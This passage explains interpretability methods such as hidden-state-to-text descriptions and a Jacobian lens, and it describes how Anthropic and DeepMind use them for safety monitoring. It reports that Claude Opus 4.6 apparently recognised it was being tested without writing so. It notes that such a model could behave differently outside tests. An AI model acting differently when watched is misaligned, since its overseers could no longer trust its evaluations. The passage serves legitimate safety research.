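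Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although it hadn't written anything to that effect. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. The findings matter because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in ordinary use, and its test outputs alone would not show this.

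The descriptions are not guaranteed to be true because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, the training explicitly rewards only descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, not accurate explanations. A misleading sentence could work just as well if the second copy had learned what it stood for. But the descriptions became more informative during training on all three models the researchers tested. Automated investigators that used them were also better at identifying what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

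Another tool, the Jacobian lens, averages derivatives from many positions in a text into one matrix per layer, which converts that layer's hidden states into readable concepts. Averaging is risky because a Jacobian depends on the input. In the small ReLU network from the beginning, averaging the top rows of J_0 at the two inputs gives (−1, 0.5), which is wrong for both. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy derivatives at some positions distorted the average. Their improved version groups similar hidden states, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

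Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate hidden states into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Fully explaining how a large model works has also proved difficult, and the Anthropic team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which Smith and several teammates described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

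Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks in full. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that we can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. The essay's main example is InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay's claim a working hypothesis.

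Two networks can have identical hidden states and still learn differently. The networks with k = 0 and k = 10 have the same hidden state for every input, so even a perfect method of reading hidden states could not distinguish them. Detecting the difference requires examining the weights or derivatives, or training a copy of each network and comparing how quickly the copies change.
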